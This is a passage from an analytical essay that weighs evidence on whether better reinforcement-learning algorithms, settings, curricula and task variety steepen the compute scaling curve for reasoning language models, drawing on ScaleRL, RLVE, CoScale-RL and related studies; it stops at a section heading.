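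The RL and thinking lines on the o1 chart happen to differ by a factor of two, but the derivation does not explain that difference by itself. As Ord noted, the numbers match only if more thinking improves performance as much as more pre-training does, which contradicts the estimates he had used in his essay. He also called some of his assumptions fairly big. The chart does not show rollout lengths, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether o1's rollouts grew longer as DeepSeek's did.

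The assumption that every step teaches the model the same amount, regardless of length, is especially doubtful. A model that writes longer rollouts can solve problems it couldn't before, so later steps may teach it more. If so, longer rollouts flatten the line by less than half.

A developer can also control the length of rollouts by capping it, penalising long ones or choosing problems that need less writing. If length stays constant, the square-root effect disappears, and a line that had fallen to half its slope would return to its full slope. The commenter suggested controlling length but saw little incentive to do so while developers were shorter of data than of compute. OpenAI was probably in that position with o1, when RL was such a small part of the training cost. This part of Ord's structural argument therefore supports Denain, because a later recipe could control rollout length,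 which would change the slope of the curve as well as its position.

The remedy has a drawback, however. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed was its base. He estimated how much better the new model did at the same output length and how much more it gained by writing longer outputs.

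| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer output |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams for AIME) | 4 points | 45 points |

On MATH level 5, the further gain came with outputs up to 30 times as long. A developer who stopped rollouts from growing would risk losing much of that gain, and the score might then rise more slowly with each step. The best approach probably lets rollouts lengthen where the extra text helps and trims them elsewhere. This would recover some, but not all, of the lost rate of improvement.

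### Whether RL raises the limit on useful thinking

Another commenter questioned Ord's comparison between RL and thinking time. For any given model, extra thinking eventually stops helping. The commenter argued that RL is meant to raise the level at which this happens, and that nobody should use it for abilities an existing model could reach by thinking longer. GPT‑5 beats GPT‑4 by a wide margin when both have a great deal of inference compute.

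The commenter proposed a test of Ord's exchange rate. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000x more RL than some earlier version. If 10,000x more RL improves a model as much as 100x more thinking, xAI should be able to match the finished Grok 4 by running 10 copies of that early version in parallel, each for 10 times longer.

Ord did not say whether he would expect that result. He agreed that RL lets a model use much longer chains of thought productively, and said that most of RL's benefit comes from this. He argued that RL therefore cannot replace rising inference costs.

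The commenter found this reasonable but much less contrarian than the essay, in which Ord had warned that RL was nearing its effective limit. On this reading, models would keep learning to do harder tasks, writing more as they did so. The commenter expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last one. Ord conceded that his sentence about the limit came across more strongly than he had intended. In the essay he had written that we may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and in the later paper he writes that we "may be losing" it.

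The commenter still expected people to pay far more for a model that could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that ordinary consumers would, many of whom pay less than a dollar a day. He thought they might accept a tenfold increase in the cost of a query but not a thousandfold one.

The commenter has found a real weakness in comparing the slopes. OpenAI drew the thinking line on its chart for a model that had already been through RL. If RL is what lets a model gain 30 points from each tenfold increase in thinking, then RL deserves some of the credit for that gain, and the 16.5 points on the training line understate its value. Ord's exchange rate describes a choice between a little more RL and a little more thinking for a model like o1. It doesn't hold once the model with less RL has stopped improving with more thinking, because no amount of thinking will then make up for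 the missing RL.

RL could raise the limit on how much thinking is useful without making the training curve steeper. For example, it could keep making new tasks possible while each one took ten times as much RL compute as the last.

### What later recipes should do if Ord is right

Given the concession about shift and slope, the structural case now depends on rollouts getting longer as tasks get harder. If that case is right, better recipes will mostly shift the training curve to the left, and any recipe that makes it steeper will do so only temporarily.

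Some improvements are bound to run out. A developer who replaces problems that the model solves 1% of the time with problems that it solves half the time gets 12 times as much information per rollout. If learning increased in proportion to information, that would add about 18 points on the o1 line. The developer cannot repeat this gain, because a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit, and problems solved half the time already reach that limit.

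Controlling rollout length could do more, because rollouts otherwise get longer and use more compute as the run goes on. A recipe that held length steady would have a steeper training curve for as long as the model could keep improving without writing more. On the structural view, this stops when the developer wants the model to do tasks that need hundreds of thousands of tokens even with none wasted. Rollouts must then lengthen again, and the slope falls.

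A recipe would count against this view if it kept a steeper slope over several tenfold increases in compute while its rollouts grew longer and its only feedback was pass or fail. The prediction does not cover recipes that score individual steps or give other detailed feedback, because they are not limited to one bit per rollout.

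## Whether better algorithms make the curve steeper

The best public evidence on this question is the study by Khatri and colleagues, which Denain cites in his reply to Ord. Before it appeared, researchers had mostly tested new RL algorithms in short runs, each with its own model, problems and software. Nobody could tell whether a method that looked good in a small run would still be ahead in a large one. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods in a single setup. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

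### How the comparison worked

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems. The researchers held out 1,000 problems, and the model attempted each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. Their curves show its average success rate.

The researchers first changed one part of the recipe at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours, and repeated the run with one choice reversed each time. The largest runs, of up to 100,000 GPU-hours, tested ScaleRL with larger batches, longer rollouts and a bigger model.

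They fitted an S-curve to each run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and irregularly. They also fitted a power law, the usual curve for pre-training, to the first half of the longest run. The power law predicted that the model would eventually solve 100% of the problems, or 74% if they left out a few more early scores. The S-curve predicted 64.5% in both cases, close to where the model levelled off.

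The longest run is less informative about slope than its size suggests. Its fitted curve has a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and an exponent B of 1.70. By this fit, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second 50,000 brought it to 98%. The successful forecast for the second half therefore mainly shows that the researchers had estimated the ceiling correctly.

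### What sets the slope

Their formula is easier to work with if s stands for the share of the total gain that the model has made so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

The term (C_mid/C)^B equals e raised to the power −B(ln C − ln C_mid), so s is an ordinary logistic curve in ln C. Its derivative with respect to ln C is B·s(1 − s), which gives the slope of the score:

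$$\frac{dR_C}{d\ln C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,s(1 - s)$$

At the midpoint, s is ½ and s(1 − s) is ¼, so the slope is (A − R_0)·B/4 per unit of the natural log of compute. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.3 of those units, so the slope is 0.58·(A − R_0)·B per tenfold increase.

A better algorithm can therefore steepen the middle of the curve by raising either the exponent or the ceiling. Changing C_mid only shifts the curve, so the midpoint slope stays the same. The slope at a given budget does change, because C_mid determines how much of the total gain the model has already made by then. After 90% of the total gain, the slope is 36% of its midpoint value, and after 98% it is 8%.

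This makes it risky to compare two recipes by their steepness at the same budget. Suppose two recipes have the same ceiling and an exponent of 1.92, but one reaches its midpoint with a fifth of the compute. The faster recipe is better at every budget, but when the slower one is at its midpoint, the faster one has already made 96% of its gain and its curve is only a sixth as steep.

Khatri and colleagues use "compute efficiency" for the effects of both B and C_mid, so a method they describe as more efficient may have a steeper curve, a shifted curve, or both.

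### The changes that mattered most

Khatri and colleagues rank three choices as most important: how the system generates rollouts during training, which loss function it uses, and how precisely it calculates the model's output.

In a typical run, 64 chips generated rollouts while another 16 updated the model. Usually, one version of the model generates a large batch of rollouts, and the training chips then make several updates from that batch. Some chips sit idle until others finish, and the later updates use rollouts from an outdated version of the model. ScaleRL instead uses PipelineRL, a published method that sends the new weights to the generating chips after every update, so that they continue their unfinished rollouts with the new weights. PipelineRL reached a similar ceiling to the usual method with much less compute.

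Khatri and colleagues report a substantially higher B with PipelineRL. In the main text, they credit the reduction in idle time. Removing a constant share of idle time would lower C_mid and leave B unchanged, so this explanation works only if the older arrangement wasted a growing share of its time as the run went on. In an appendix, they instead credit the fresher rollouts and write that PipelineRL changes the ceiling, although their abstract says that this choice mainly affects efficiency.

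The loss function is the quantity that each update is meant to improve. Because the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, the algorithm measures how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote it. DeepSeek's GRPO and a popular variant called DAPO use a safeguard called clipping. If a helpful token's probability has already risen by more than a set limit (20% in GRPO), the token drops out of the update.

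*RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, an overview of this research, explains why clipping can do harm. Words such as "wait", which a model uses to start correcting itself, are rare at first. Their probability jumps after the first update, so clipping removes them from later updates. CISPO, a loss function from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits their weight but keeps them in the update.

In the early comparisons, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO was also very sensitive to the clipping limit. Khatri and colleagues show in their appendix that it levelled off at 53% with a limit of 0.26 and at 48% with a limit of 0.27. Three repeat runs of ScaleRL suggested a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling, so this 5-point gap is probably real. CISPO performed almost equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8.

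Numerical precision matters because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm then treats the difference as a change in the model. Using 32-bit numbers in the output layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

If the model started at 30% and B stayed the same, that higher ceiling would make the curve 41% steeper at the midpoint. The true figure is probably lower, because Khatri and colleagues cite this fix as one that didn't improve both ceiling and efficiency.

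### Whether ScaleRL has twice the slope of GRPO

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with versions of four published recipes, using the same model and problems.

| Recipe | How it generates rollouts | Loss function | 32-bit output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRPO | In alternating phases | GRPO | No |
| DAPO | In alternating phases | DAPO | No |
| Magistral (from Mistral) | Continuously | DAPO | No |
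| MiniMax-M1 | In alternating phases | CISPO | Yes |
| ScaleRL | Continuously | CISPO | Yes |

ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61%. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimates from the plotted curves that its slope is more than twice that of GRPO. He says this also holds with compute on a logarithmic axis. The appendix describes the rival recipes but does not list their fitted parameters, so his estimate depends on how he read the plot.

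The other results in the paper do make a doubling plausible. The table of fitted values gives ScaleRL an exponent of 1.92. If the model starts at 30%, ScaleRL's slope at the midpoint is 0.58 × 1.92 × 31 points, or about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. A recipe with the same exponent would have half that slope if it levelled off at about 46%. If its exponent were also lower, by as much as DAPO's was in a later test, a ceiling of about 48% would be enough. DAPO reached exactly that ceiling with the worse of its two clipping limits. (With a start of 20% or 40%, the ceiling would have to be about 43% or 52%.)

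Denain is therefore probably right about GRPO, but most of the difference could come from the ceiling. By the same arithmetic, ScaleRL's slope is only about 1.5 times that of DAPO with its better clipping limit. ScaleRL's apparent advantage depends a good deal on how well the older recipe was tuned.

GRPO's run also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before the model had finished. This apparently did not happen in o1's run. Khatri and colleagues found that runs of this size usually broke down once 10–15% of rollouts were cut off. In ScaleRL's runs with the same model and batch size, that share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

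OpenAI's chart, by contrast, shows o1 improving steadily over a hundredfold increase in compute, so its undisclosed recipe avoided this kind of breakdown over that range. An algorithm that doubles the slope of an unstable public recipe may do much less for one that is already stable.

### What each change adds to a good recipe

The runs in which the researchers undid one ScaleRL choice are a better guide to how much a competent recipe can still be improved. The large differences in ceiling mostly disappeared. All the versions levelled off within about 2 points of each other, even with DAPO's loss function put back or the 32-bit fix removed. Several of the changes seem to protect against the same instability, so once a recipe has some of them, the rest add little to the ceiling.

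The remaining difference was mainly in efficiency. To compare exponents fairly, the researchers refitted all the curves with the same ceiling. ScaleRL then had an exponent B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss function, so its curve was about 14% steeper.

Even a 14% steeper slope would noticeably reduce the compute needed for a large improvement. If the o1 line gained 18.7 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 16.5, going from 20% to 80% would take about 1,600x the compute instead of 4,300x. Doubling the slope would reduce this much further, to 66x.

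It's hard to know whether a 14% difference is meaningful, however. Khatri and colleagues say they can't easily estimate a margin of error for B. When they varied the number of rollouts per problem between 8 and 32, the fitted exponent ranged from 1.92 to 2.44, yet they describe the curves as essentially unchanged. A slightly lower ceiling had offset the higher exponent. Fixing the ceiling removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison with DAPO, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence for a small change in slope.

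Khatri and colleagues describe the effect of ScaleRL's curriculum inconsistently, and the same contrast between weak and strong recipes may explain why. The curriculum permanently drops a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of its past attempts. In the paper's section on individual changes, they report that this raises the ceiling, but the abstract, introduction and their 2026 ICLR slides list the curriculum among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. The test behind the first claim used an earlier, weaker recipe, and they write that changes which improved both ceiling and efficiency at that stage usually affected only efficiency in the final recipe.

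One would also expect this curriculum to affect efficiency. Early in training, few problems are easy for the model, so dropping them saves little, but the saving grows as more problems become easy. A saving that grows with compute makes the curve steeper, at least until no hard problems are left.

Outsiders don't know which of these improvements o1 already had. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a newsletter article about the study, says most of the key ideas in language modelling are public but open laboratories rarely have the resources to combine them well. If OpenAI had already combined several of them by 2024, the closer comparison is with the runs that had one choice undone, which suggest modest gains in slope. If o1's recipe resembled early GRPO, better algorithms could have increased the slope much more.

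### Longer rollouts, larger batches and a bigger model

Other changes raised ScaleRL's own ceiling, at a cost in compute.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Exponent B | Midpoint in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

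Allowing longer rollouts hardly changed the exponent, but it moved the midpoint 4.4 times further to the right and raised the ceiling by 3.5 points. The shift in the midpoint is consistent with the structural argument that longer rollouts increase the compute RL needs, and the higher ceiling is consistent with the objection that they let a model learn things it otherwise couldn't.

ScaleRL does not really test the prediction, which only a pass-or-fail recipe with growing rollouts could refute. It uses pass-or-fail rewards, but its standard runs stop the model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens and tell it to answer, so the rollouts could not keep lengthening as DeepSeek's did. Even in the longest run, the fitted part covers less than a hundredfold increase in compute, and much of that is on the flat part of the curve.

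In runs with small batches, the model stopped improving on outside tests even as it kept improving on held-out problems like those it had trained on. With larger batches, it kept improving on both. OpenAI's chart shows scores on AIME, an outside test, so a change like this could steepen a line like o1's by more than the curves fitted to held-out scores suggest. Khatri and colleagues did find that AIME scores generally rose along with held-out scores, but they didn't fit curves to predict generalisation.

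The larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. That is a bigger improvement than most of the algorithmic changes produced, but it came from Scout's size and pre-training, and the horizontal axis does not include pre-training compute. Scout also has the lowest exponent in the table. A developer who repeats the o1 recipe on a stronger base model may get much better scores for the same RL compute without a better algorithm.

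The steepness of the curve also depends on the subject. In a single run that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming together, the exponent was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming. This difference is much larger than the one between CISPO and DAPO within ScaleRL, and it is a good reason not to apply the slope of o1's AIME line to other kinds of task.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and some programming, and mostly from one small model. The longest run used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, on newer chips, but most of the comparisons between algorithms used between 4% and 16% of that. These comparisons can show that the choice of algorithm changes the curve at this scale, but we can only guess whether the same choice matters for a model many times larger. The 32-bit fix gives some reason for optimism, because it made little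 difference to the small model within ScaleRL but improved results for the larger Scout.

### Settings that should change with compute

Every curve so far shows a run with fixed settings. In pre-training, developers choose a larger model and more data when they have more compute, and RL developers might likewise get better results by adjusting the settings to their compute budget.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested this with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three small language models. They measured compute by the number of rollouts, which is the product of three quantities:

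$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

Here B_p is the number of problems in each batch (unrelated to the exponent B), n is the number of rollouts per problem, and M is the number of updates. With a fixed budget, using more rollouts per problem means doing fewer updates.

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept 32 problems in each batch and varied n, the number of rollouts per problem, from 8 to 2,048. They fitted an S-curve to the scores for each value of n. Runs with more rollouts per problem improved more slowly at first but levelled off later, so the best value of n rose with the budget. It stopped rising at 512, which remained the best choice even when they tried 2,048.

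The pattern held for both easy and hard problems, but for different reasons. On easy problems, which the base model solved in 30–60% of its attempts, extra rollouts mostly made the model more reliable. On hard problems, which it solved in at most about 6%, they helped it find rare successes. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 512 rollouts has only a 0.6% chance of containing no successes, compared with 85% for a group of 16.

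Khatri and colleagues found that varying rollouts per problem made hardly any difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to keep the batch the same size. Cheng and colleagues covered a far wider range and let the batch grow. They also found that the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, should rise with the square root of the batch size. Enlarging the batch without adjusting the learning rate would have slowed training and could have made large batches look worse than they are.

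*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found a similar pattern in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The neural networks were small and learned to play from scratch, so the results provide little direct evidence about language models. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 6 in Starpilot (a scaling exponent of 0.39) and 3.3 in Craftax (0.26), while the best network size grew by a factor of 7 to 8.

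These rules were tested by using them to choose settings for runs ten times larger than those used to fit them. In Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0, while the best settings found in a full search scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. Developers may therefore be able to use much smaller runs to find good settings for a large one.

Zheng and colleagues also measured performance with an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often each would beat the others. When they adjusted the settings for each compute budget, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Trends in the games' own scores did not extrapolate well. Unlike an exam score, an Elo rating has no maximum, so some of the flattening in RL curves may come from the choice of measure. But the researchers doubt that such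 scaling laws exist for every environment, and in Craftax the best network size did not always grow with compute.

### Whether fixed settings hide a steeper curve

Cheng and colleagues drew the curves for all values of n on one chart and traced the highest score at each budget. This upper boundary, or frontier, shows what a developer could achieve by choosing the right settings for each budget. A curve with fixed settings can touch the frontier but never rise above it.

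A smooth curve for fixed settings has the same slope as the frontier at the budget where they touch. Below that budget, the fixed settings do worse than the frontier, so their curve has to climb faster to reach it. Above that budget, their curve is flatter and falls below the frontier. Fixed settings therefore understate the achievable slope above the budget they suit best and overstate it below that budget.

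Two of the fitted curves for ScaleRL illustrate this. The table assumes that the model starts at 30% with either batch size.

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per step | 2,048 rollouts per step | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% | 59% |
| 25,000 | 61% | 58% | 61% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% | 64% |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the run with the smaller batch gains 2 points and the run with the larger batch gains 18. A developer who used whichever batch size was better at each amount of compute would gain 5. Judging from the small-batch run alone would therefore make more RL look nearly useless, while relying on the large-batch run would greatly overestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase.

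The slope of the o1 chart could overstate or understate the returns to more training compute. OpenAI described the horizontal axis as compute spent during training, so the points probably come from successive stages of a single run. If OpenAI chose settings to suit the full length of that run, the early points would fall below the best score achievable with that much compute, making the line too steep. The line would be too shallow if OpenAI copied settings from much smaller experiments, because the later points would then fall short. OpenAI has not published how it chose the settings.

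Adjusting the settings should still help developers who train for much longer than OpenAI did in 2024, because it keeps a run from flattening earlier than necessary. But this benefit is limited, since Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts stops rising when the base model and the problems stay the same. They expect this to hold in general, much as a larger network eventually stops helping in supervised learning unless it also gets more data.

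## Whether better tasks and curricula make the curve steeper

Most of the evidence on algorithms comes from runs that used the same training problems throughout. Khatri and colleagues left it to later work to study how returns depend on the training data. Denain attributes much of the progress since o1 to better and more varied tasks, so his argument depends on what happens when the training problems change.

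### When a group of rollouts teaches the model something

GRPO and similar algorithms learn by comparing rollouts on the same problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all 16 rollouts succeed with probability p^16 and all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16. The chance of a mixed result, the only kind that changes the model, is therefore

$$P = 1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99^16, or 85%, so about 15% of groups are mixed. At 50%, nearly all groups are mixed. At 95%, all 16 succeed 44% of the time, so about 56% of groups are mixed. The last column of the table gives the average number of rollouts needed per useful group, which is 16 divided by the chance of a mixed result.

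| Success rate | Chance of a mixed result | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 16 |
| 70% | 99.7% | 16 |
| 95% | 56% | 29 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, it moves down this table. A useful group takes 1.8 times as many rollouts at 95% as at 50%, and 6.7 times as many at 99%. Because this overhead grows as training continues, it flattens the curve. Some systems, including DAPO, discard the uniform groups and sample more problems until the batch is full. That keeps the updates the same size, but the discarded rollouts still use compute.

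An average score can hide how few training problems still produce mixed groups. Suppose a model solves 66% of its training problems on average, about where the o1 line ends on AIME. If it solves every problem 66% of the time, almost every group is mixed. If it solves two-thirds of the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, the average is the same but only 15% of groups are mixed. OpenAI has not published the success rates on o1's training problems, so o1 may have been running out of useful problems even at a middling score.

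The remedy is to keep replacing problems. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments for them. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a group of 16. One suggested including some tasks that the model cannot solve yet, because they become learnable later, and dropping tasks once the model solves them about 70% of the time. By the formula, nearly every group is still mixed at 70%, so the reason for dropping them must be that the model learns more from harder tasks.

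Developers also need to choose tasks again for each new model. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), gpt-oss-120b attempted 15,470 problems that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. Each problem was classed as never, sometimes or always solved by each model, and 32.3% fell into a different class for gpt-oss-120b than for GPT-5-nano.

### Tasks that get harder as the model improves

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Each program also has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list to be sorted. Training starts at the easiest level. Whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, the program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

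The researchers compared adaptive difficulty with fixed difficulty by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. When the fixed range covered only easy problems, the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was wide enough to include problems far too hard for the model, the share stayed above zero but well below its level under adaptive difficulty, and the model learned more slowly. Adaptive difficulty therefore let the model reach a higher level of performance than the narrow range did, and it used less compute than the wide range. The lower compute use could mean that the training curve shifted or that it became steeper.

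A developer can find a good fixed difficulty range for one environment by trial and error, but this is hardly practical for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, the top difficulty level after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of them and still gave worse results.

Their most striking result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average on six benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training on the 400 new environments instead raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

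This gain is best described as a higher ceiling, not a steeper slope. Counting the 20,000 GPU-hours already used, the extra training on old problems gained about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the training on new environments gained about 145. But we shouldn't expect another tenfold increase to bring 145 points, because the new tasks started a fresh curve where the old one had levelled off, and a fresh curve climbs quickly at first. If a commercial developer also changes its tasks between models, a line drawn through their scores mixes the slope of each run with the jumps between task sets.

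### Why harder problems do not always help

Adding difficult problems is useful only if the model sometimes solves them. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) tested this on small models with MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Adding the two hardest levels to the three easiest brought no significant gain at any model size, and the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 38.4% to 36.6%.

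In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), RL helped most on problems that the model had solved less than 20% of the time. The model never solved 10 of the 156 test problems, before or after training. RL can make rare successes common, but it needs some successes to learn from. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that adding rollouts stopped helping sooner on hard problem sets than on easy ones, because much of the extra compute went to problems that gave little or no signal.

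Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, tried to get the model past that barrier before RL began. They gave it several worked solutions to each hard problem, and used a problem in RL only once the model could solve it at least 5% of the time. If RL then stalled on a group of problems, they increased the number of rollouts per problem.

One experiment used a problem from the 2025 AIME that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had failed in all 4,096 attempts. After training on 50 correct solutions written by a much larger model, the model succeeded in 7 of 512 attempts. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts would contain both successes and failures only 20% of the time, but a group of 512 almost always would. With groups of 512, RL raised the success rate to 80% in 50 steps. The model also learned to solve eight new versions of the problem with different numbers, so it had not just memorised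 the answer.

The main experiment used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and about 32,000 worked solutions to combinatorics and probability problems. The model's score on such problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, rose from 24.7% to 40.7%. The researchers also trained a version on the same number of solutions, but only one per problem, then applied several published RL methods to it. GRPO reached 16.7% and ScaleRL's method 19.1%, both below the untrained model. The choice of algorithm mattered much less than how they prepared the problems. On a test of general reasoning, however, CoScale-RL did no better than ordinary RL.

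CoScale-RL enabled the model to solve problems that it could not have learned to solve through RL alone. But much of the gain came from worked solutions written by a stronger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to draw on, so it would need to get solutions from human experts or some other source.

Chen and colleagues also tested the allocation of rollouts on its own, keeping the total equal. One run used 80 rollouts for each of 10 problems, while the other used 40 for each easier problem and 160 for each harder one. The uneven allocation did better on pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Nearly all of the difference came from two hard problems that were never learned under the even allocation. This too looks like a higher ceiling, though ten problems is a very small sample.

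### Mixing easy and hard problems

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, asked which problems to train on when only a few hundred are available. They wrote programs to generate problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid, and sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of ten existing models got them right. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or a mixture of the three levels. The table gives accuracy on a mixed test set.

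| Subject and training set | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

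In counting, training on 100 mixed problems gave the same accuracy as training on 500 easy ones, which the researchers describe as up to five times the sample efficiency. Every counting run lasted 300 steps, so the mixed set required fewer problems but no less compute. This saving would not move the curve on a chart like OpenAI's, which plots accuracy against training compute.

The headline number also overstates how general the mixed set's advantage is. With 500 counting problems, the easy set won by almost 9 points. On graphs, the mixed set never won, partly because harder graphs need longer answers and the model often hit its limit of 2,048 tokens before finishing. Training on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and left the model worse than before, which makes the mixed set look especially good at that size. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration only once and present the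 results as hypotheses. Their experiment shows that the choice of problems can matter as much as the number, but it used only one compute budget per subject, so it can't show whether that choice changes the slope of the curve.

### How much variety adds

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of their environments, keeping the rest of the training setup identical. Larger collections consistently gave better results on 50 environments that the models had never seen. One environment can already generate unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from variety. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that adding environments for agents helps, but that the gains soon fade unless the new ones are different.

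The most detailed study is *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They count tasks and environments separately. An environment here is a setting, with its tools, rules and checks, in which a model can attempt many tasks. They increased the number of environments, tasks and rollouts one at a time, each over a 32-fold range. In the comparisons of environments and tasks, every run had the same number of updates and almost the same number of tokens.

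They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, L, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where D is the quantity they varied, K is a constant and L_∞ is the part that no amount of D removes. A larger α means faster improvement. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Ten times as many environments therefore removes 61% of the removable part of L, ten times as many tasks removes 45%, and ten times as many rollouts on the same tasks removes only 22%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that they tried.

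How new environments differ from existing ones matters a great deal. New random content in the same setting had an α of only 0.07. In software engineering, training on 64 variants of one code repository gave 18.0% success on unfamiliar repositories, while training on 8 variants each of 8 repositories gave 26.1% with the same compute.

These exponents describe scaling with the number of environments, not with compute. At a fixed budget, more variety gives a higher score. It makes the compute curve steeper only if the developer keeps adding variety as the budget grows. He and colleagues also tested this by comparing three ways of spending a growing budget that had to cover both training and creating data. One put nearly all of the growth into more rollouts, which they describe as the usual practice. Another divided the data budget equally, following the rule for pre-training. The third, their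 own plan, used the fitted exponents and favoured environments and tasks.

The three plans scored within about a point of each other at budgets up to four times the smallest. At 32 times, they scored 42.9%, 47.3% and 51.3% respectively. The gaps grew with the budget, so the better plans had steeper curves. This is the clearest example of a steeper curve among the studies of training tasks.

The compute saved gives an estimate of how much steeper the curve became. At the largest budget, their plan was 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice and 1.4 times as efficient as the equal division. If these advantages grew from almost nothing over an eightfold increase in budget, their plan's curve was about a third steeper than the usual practice's and a fifth steeper than the equal division's. The comparison with the equal division is the better guide to the effect of tasks, because that plan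 also enlarged the model as the budget grew. The usual practice kept the model small, so some of its disadvantage had nothing to do with tasks.

On the o1 line, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. If the slope were a fifth steeper, it would take about 1,100 times as much. That would be a useful gain, but it is far short of doubling the slope. The largest model He and colleagues studied had 14 billion parameters, so they have not tested the plan at the scale of frontier models.

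### Whether better environments should cause a jump

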